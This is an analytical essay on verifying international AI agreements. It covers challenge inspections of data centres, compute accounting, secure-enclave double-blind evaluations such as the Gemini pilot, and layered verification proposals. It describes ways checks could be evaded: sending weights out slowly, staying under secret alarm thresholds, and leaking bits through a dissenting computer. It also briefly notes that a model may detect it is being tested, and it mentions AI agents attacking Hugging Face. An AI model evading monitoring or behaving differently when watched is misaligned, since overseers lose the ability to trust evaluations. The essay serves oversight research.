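| 24 | Automatic alarm, with an order to preserve records |
| 30 | Operator's explanation is due, and the inspectorate gives notice |
| 54 | Latest time for inspectors to enter |
| 87 | A training run would reach the banned level |

**Request.** The alarm produces a file with the site's location, the suspected violation and the meter readings. There is no informer to protect, so the inspectorate can show the operator all the evidence. The operator blames a faulty cooling system. This is plausible, but the operator can't provide readings that confirm it, so the inspectorate goes ahead.

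If the accuser had first used the draft's separate procedure for clarifying a concern, the host state would have had five days to answer, and the training run could have finished by then.

The operator has 24 hours to prepare for the visit, but the order to preserve records took effect six hours before the operator received notice. The operator can use the 24 hours to find escorts, separate customer data and identify its most sensitive code. It is not allowed to delete logs, replace chips or reset meters.

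Guarding a lab's perimeter does little to contain a model, because its weights can leave over a network cable. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could transmit in 160 seconds. The draft treaty lets officials search people and vehicles during the wait for entry, but its article on challenge inspections doesn't mention cables.

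The inspection perimeter has to include network connections, remote accounts and backup sites. Disconnecting the data centre would cut off its customers, so the operator records how much data leaves and asks permission for large transfers. Inspectors don't need to read the traffic, but a violator could still send a model out slowly, hidden among customers' data.

The operator must preserve the job log, the power readings for each rack of chips and the records of who started each job. It must also save a copy of any running job before stopping it, because chips lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off. The copy may contain model weights, so it stays in sealed storage at the site.

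**Managed access.** Inspectors start with checks that reveal little and go further only if they find a discrepancy. Much as chemical inspectors balance a plant's materials, they can balance its computing time:

chip-hours available = logged work + idle time + time out of service

Over 54 hours, 20,000 chips provide 1,080,000 chip-hours. The log records 648,000 chip-hours of work and lists the other 432,000 as idle. If the chips listed as idle had been training a model, they would have done about 62 percent of the computing needed to reach the banned level.

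| Check | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and read serial numbers | Whether the declaration is accurate | All the work on the chips |
| Compare the job log with rack power readings | How many "idle" chips were busy | Code, weights and customer data |
| Re-run a sample of logged jobs | Whether the logged work was real | The contents, if the test reports only a match |
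| Read the code of an unexplained job | Whether it was training a model | The weights and unrelated code |

The power readings could quickly resolve the question. If 8,000 of the 20,000 chips were secretly busy, inspectors who checked the readings of ten randomly chosen chips would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 8,000. If all ten readings matched the log, the cooling explanation would be much more plausible, and the inspectors could examine the cooling system instead of the lab's code.

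An operator who knew the alarm's exact setting could try to stay below it. On 4,000 chips, the same training run would draw only 4 unexplained megawatts and finish in about a week. The inspectorate should therefore keep the setting secret and check some sites at random.

The inspectors report the number of unexplained chip-hours, the checks they made and any access the operator refused. They can leave out customers' names and the lab's training methods. If the cooling system was faulty, they can clear the operator without seeing any code. If they find unapproved training in the code, the operator has already broken the agreement, even though the run has not reached the banned level.

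If the operator had destroyed the evidence, the log would no longer match the codes the operator had sent to the outside body, or the saved job would be missing. Inspectors might never learn what the chips had been doing, but they could still prove that the operator had broken its duty to preserve records. The penalty for that needs to be about as severe as the penalty for secret training, or a guilty operator would do better to delete the evidence.

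## Checking an AI system without seeing its secrets

In the hypothetical data centre case, inspectors who found an unexplained job would have had to read its code. A computer could instead read the code and report only whether it broke the rules, much as blinding software reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. This works only if both sides trust the computer. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations published a test of the idea on one of Google's models.

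### How a secure enclave works

Evaluators normally send their questions to a model on the company's computers, where the company can read them. If the questions get into training data, even by accident, the next model may do well only because it has seen the test. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies guard their weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

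A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

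Encryption alone would not protect the evaluator's questions, because the program inside the enclave could still send them to someone. The evaluator therefore needs to know which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the system records that layer's hash, the same kind of short code that can protect a lab's logs, and the chip signs the hashes. This signed report is called a hardware attestation. The evaluator sends its questions only if the hashes match those of software it trusts. The report must also include a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

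This protects one customer from the company that owns the machine. A double-blind evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other. That is easy if both can read the whole program. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer by typing their bank balances into an enclave whose program outputs the richer one's name and then deletes everything.

But a lab's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and so may an evaluator's code for scoring the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out part of its code, as long as the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like add two tables of numbers. None of them can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve code it can't read without exposing its questions.

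### The Gemini test

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, evaluated it with questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmark developer MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The two sides submitted and approved code through PySyft, software supplied by the nonprofit OpenMined. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content.

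Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in steps:

1. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
2. Each party requests a hardware attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, each uploads a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write code to fit.
4. Each uploads its real model or questions, along with its partly blacked-out code.
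5. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs only what both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel processor that encrypted the main memory. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's account, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its evaluation.

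| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes | No |
| The model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes | No safety score |

The public therefore learned how the method works but not how safe Gemini is. AVERI took no payment, so a client's fee was not the reason the result stayed secret.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, a figure taken from Nvidia's 2023 work on the chip rather than measured during the Gemini test. They found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. An earlier trial supports this. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft for a calculation that took just over a minute, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that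 the trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, which was five years old, and the test had five rows of data. Because neither side was risking a secret, the trial couldn't show whether their lawyers and security staff would accept the arrangement. The Gemini test did show this, which is probably its most useful result.

### Where the test still relied on Google

The approved list of functions was supposed to let AVERI trust code it couldn't read. But rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code was neither inspected nor covered by the list.

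The check also relied on trusting Google. Its cloud service ran the machine, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not rebuild it exactly to confirm that the enclave was running the same version. An enclave normally protects a customer unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but in this case the cloud company was also the lab being examined.

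*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical report supports the slightly weaker claim that the arrangement protected the questions well against accidental leaks into training data, which was its main purpose, but less well against a company determined to cheat. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with someone else verifying the attestation, would remove part of that weakness.

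The model also fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model has 2 terabytes of weights, which would fill at least 25 such chips, and the links between the chips would need encryption too. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

### Two tasks for a treaty

AVERI had to trust that Google was running its other computers as it said, but a state checking a rival can't assume that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and divides the problem of checking it into two tasks.

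The inspectors' first task is to check that a lab did the computing it declared, and that the models, data and code comply with the rules. The second is to find undeclared computing, which could be secret work at a known data centre or work at an undeclared one.

A violator will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden site only 20 percent of the time, a sensible violator would build a hidden site, so the system's effective detection rate would be 20 percent, even with better enclaves.

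Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks.

| Layer | Checking declared computing | Finding undeclared computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the code and data behind each result | Records expose extra work; chips could refuse to run without permission | States may be able to hack current chips |
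| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declaration | Traffic exposes extra work at known sites | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Readings expose extra work at known sites | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret work or sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
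| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers expose false declarations | Inconsistent answers expose secret work or sites | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages expose false declarations | The same sources expose secret work or sites | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

Taps and sensors can monitor only the data centres where they are installed. To cover hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would add a system to track chips from factory to destruction, or sealed servers that block banned work. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater.

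Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips and a violator could spread one training run over many small sites. Chips already sold are harder to track because inspectors would have to trace their owners.

The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. The paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors from OpenAI. If that many people knew of a violation and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of staff a project needs, so reporting by staff may become a weaker check as AI improves.

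### A data centre that both sides trust

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) look for a way to check declared computing that would satisfy even rival armies and intelligence agencies. They doubt that states can wait for more secure AI chips, because new security features would take years to reach most data centres and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

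They suggest simple monitoring devices outside the AI chips instead. Each would do one job and could use older manufacturing methods, which makes it easier for both states to inspect or build together. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could get such devices into use in as little as several months. Suppose that an American lab has to prove its compliance to China:

1. Devices on the lab's network calculate a hash of the data that passes through. China receives the hashes but not the data.
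2. China later asks about some of the hashes, and the lab sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes. If they match, the lab has supplied the real data.
4. A program tests the data against the agreed rules, and only the verdict leaves the building.

China can keep its test secret too. This matters because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and because a lab that knows the questions can prepare for them. The hashes could come from enclaves in existing AI chips instead of from network devices. Harack and colleagues suggest using both at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

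The neutral data centre is the least convincing part. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, argues that rival states should not try to agree on a chip they both trust. Nuclear researchers have tried to do this for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing the impurities in the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

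In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computers. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party each have a set of computers in a guarded room at the inspected data centre. All three sets receive the same data and must reach the same verdict before anything leaves. The outgoing message travels as light through a glass fibre that splits in two, so the inspected state sees exactly what the inspecting state receives. Inspectors can check the splitter with a microscope because it can be made of fused glass alone.

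This plan is more convincing for rivals because they would have to trust glass and guards rather than each other's electronics, but it has gaps. A state could deliberately make its computer disagree and leak one bit of information each time, so the two sides would need to limit the number of such faults. The basic network taps would capture requests and answers entering and leaving a group of chips, but training mostly moves data between the chips themselves. To monitor training, inspectors would need to treat a much larger group of chips as one unit or tap far faster connections.

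### Whether technology removes the conflict

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could let the United States and China check each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets". The Gemini test supports a modest version of this claim, that an enclave removes most of the conflict between access and secrecy when both sides know the question in advance and trust the chip's manufacturer.

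Harack accepts that existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but might not protect state secrets from a great power. Past failures of security hardware support this caution. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security components in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

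The technology can also shift the risk of exposure from the AI lab to the chip manufacturer. Before relying on a chip's signature, a suspicious state may want to examine the chip's design and factory. That would expose the secrets of the manufacturer, which has not agreed to any treaty and may have more to lose than the lab.

A narrow verdict protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the enclave reports only pass or fail for each. The report can carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. An evaluator who ran the test daily and could use every bit to steal weights would still need more than four million years to copy a 2-terabyte model. But a useful training trick might fit in one sentence, far less than 1.25 kilobytes. Enclaves are therefore much better at protecting weights than ideas, unless the parties also restrict which questions the test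 can include.

Scher and Thiergart think most of these tools are years from being ready, but they argue that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could enter data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

Another option is to limit how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer customers, because a million tokens of text take up only a few megabytes. But a full training update for a trillion-parameter model could be 2 terabytes, so training such a model across many groups would be impractical. Better compression of the updates would weaken this limit.

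Inspectors who count chips or check a cable during these visits learn nothing about a lab's code, but they also can't verify every kind of rule. Cameras and slow cables can help verify a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule that every model must pass a safety test before use. Scher and Thiergart are right that states could start with physical access, but the agreement would have to contain rules that inspectors can check that way.

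### Questions an enclave cannot answer

A hardware attestation covers the software in one enclave at one time. A lab could submit a more cautious version of a model than the one its customers use, and the attestation would still be genuine. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the lab also run the model in an enclave when serving customers, so that evaluators can confirm that the weights and code are the same. A model with the same weights can still behave differently if the lab adds instructions, filters or tools, so the comparison needs to include those.

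A lab cannot prepare its model for test questions that are kept secret, but the model may still detect that it is being tested, so evaluators also need evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. An enclave cannot show what the lab's staff know, so evaluators still need interviews and internal records.

Fixed tests are poorly suited to investigating something unexpected, such as why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because investigators need each answer to decide what to ask next. Baker and colleagues consider letting human auditors adapt their tests as they go, but every intermediate result reveals a little more of what the lab wants to protect. AI auditors could do the same work and then have their memories wiped, which would solve the secrecy problem, but they might not be reliable. The Hugging Face investigators had the same doubt about the AI agents that read their transcripts.

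A perfect result from one data centre doesn't show whether there is another. Verifiers need chip records, informants or intelligence to find a second one, and then the right to send inspectors there.

### What exists so far

Much of the technical work is recent, and some of the best information about it comes from the people doing it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running declared work, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

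| Tool | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now and familiar from other fields |
| Enclaves in commercial AI chips | On sale, but possibly not secure against states |
| Double-blind evaluation | Piloted with one small model on one chip |
| Network taps combined with re-running declared work | Pilot under construction |
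| Devices that remove hidden signals from network traffic | Research prototype, with no version fit for a treaty |
| A neutral data centre or evaluation room for rival states | Proposed |
| Chips or servers that refuse banned work | Proposed |

Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary widely. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, using mostly parts already on sale, at less than a tenth of the cost of the chips it monitors. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

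The estimates partly measure different things, since buying parts takes less time than showing that a hostile state can't defeat them. Testing like Lucid's addresses whether a state could defeat the parts, but a government-funded team attacking a few racks is a much weaker opponent than a state protecting its own secret project.
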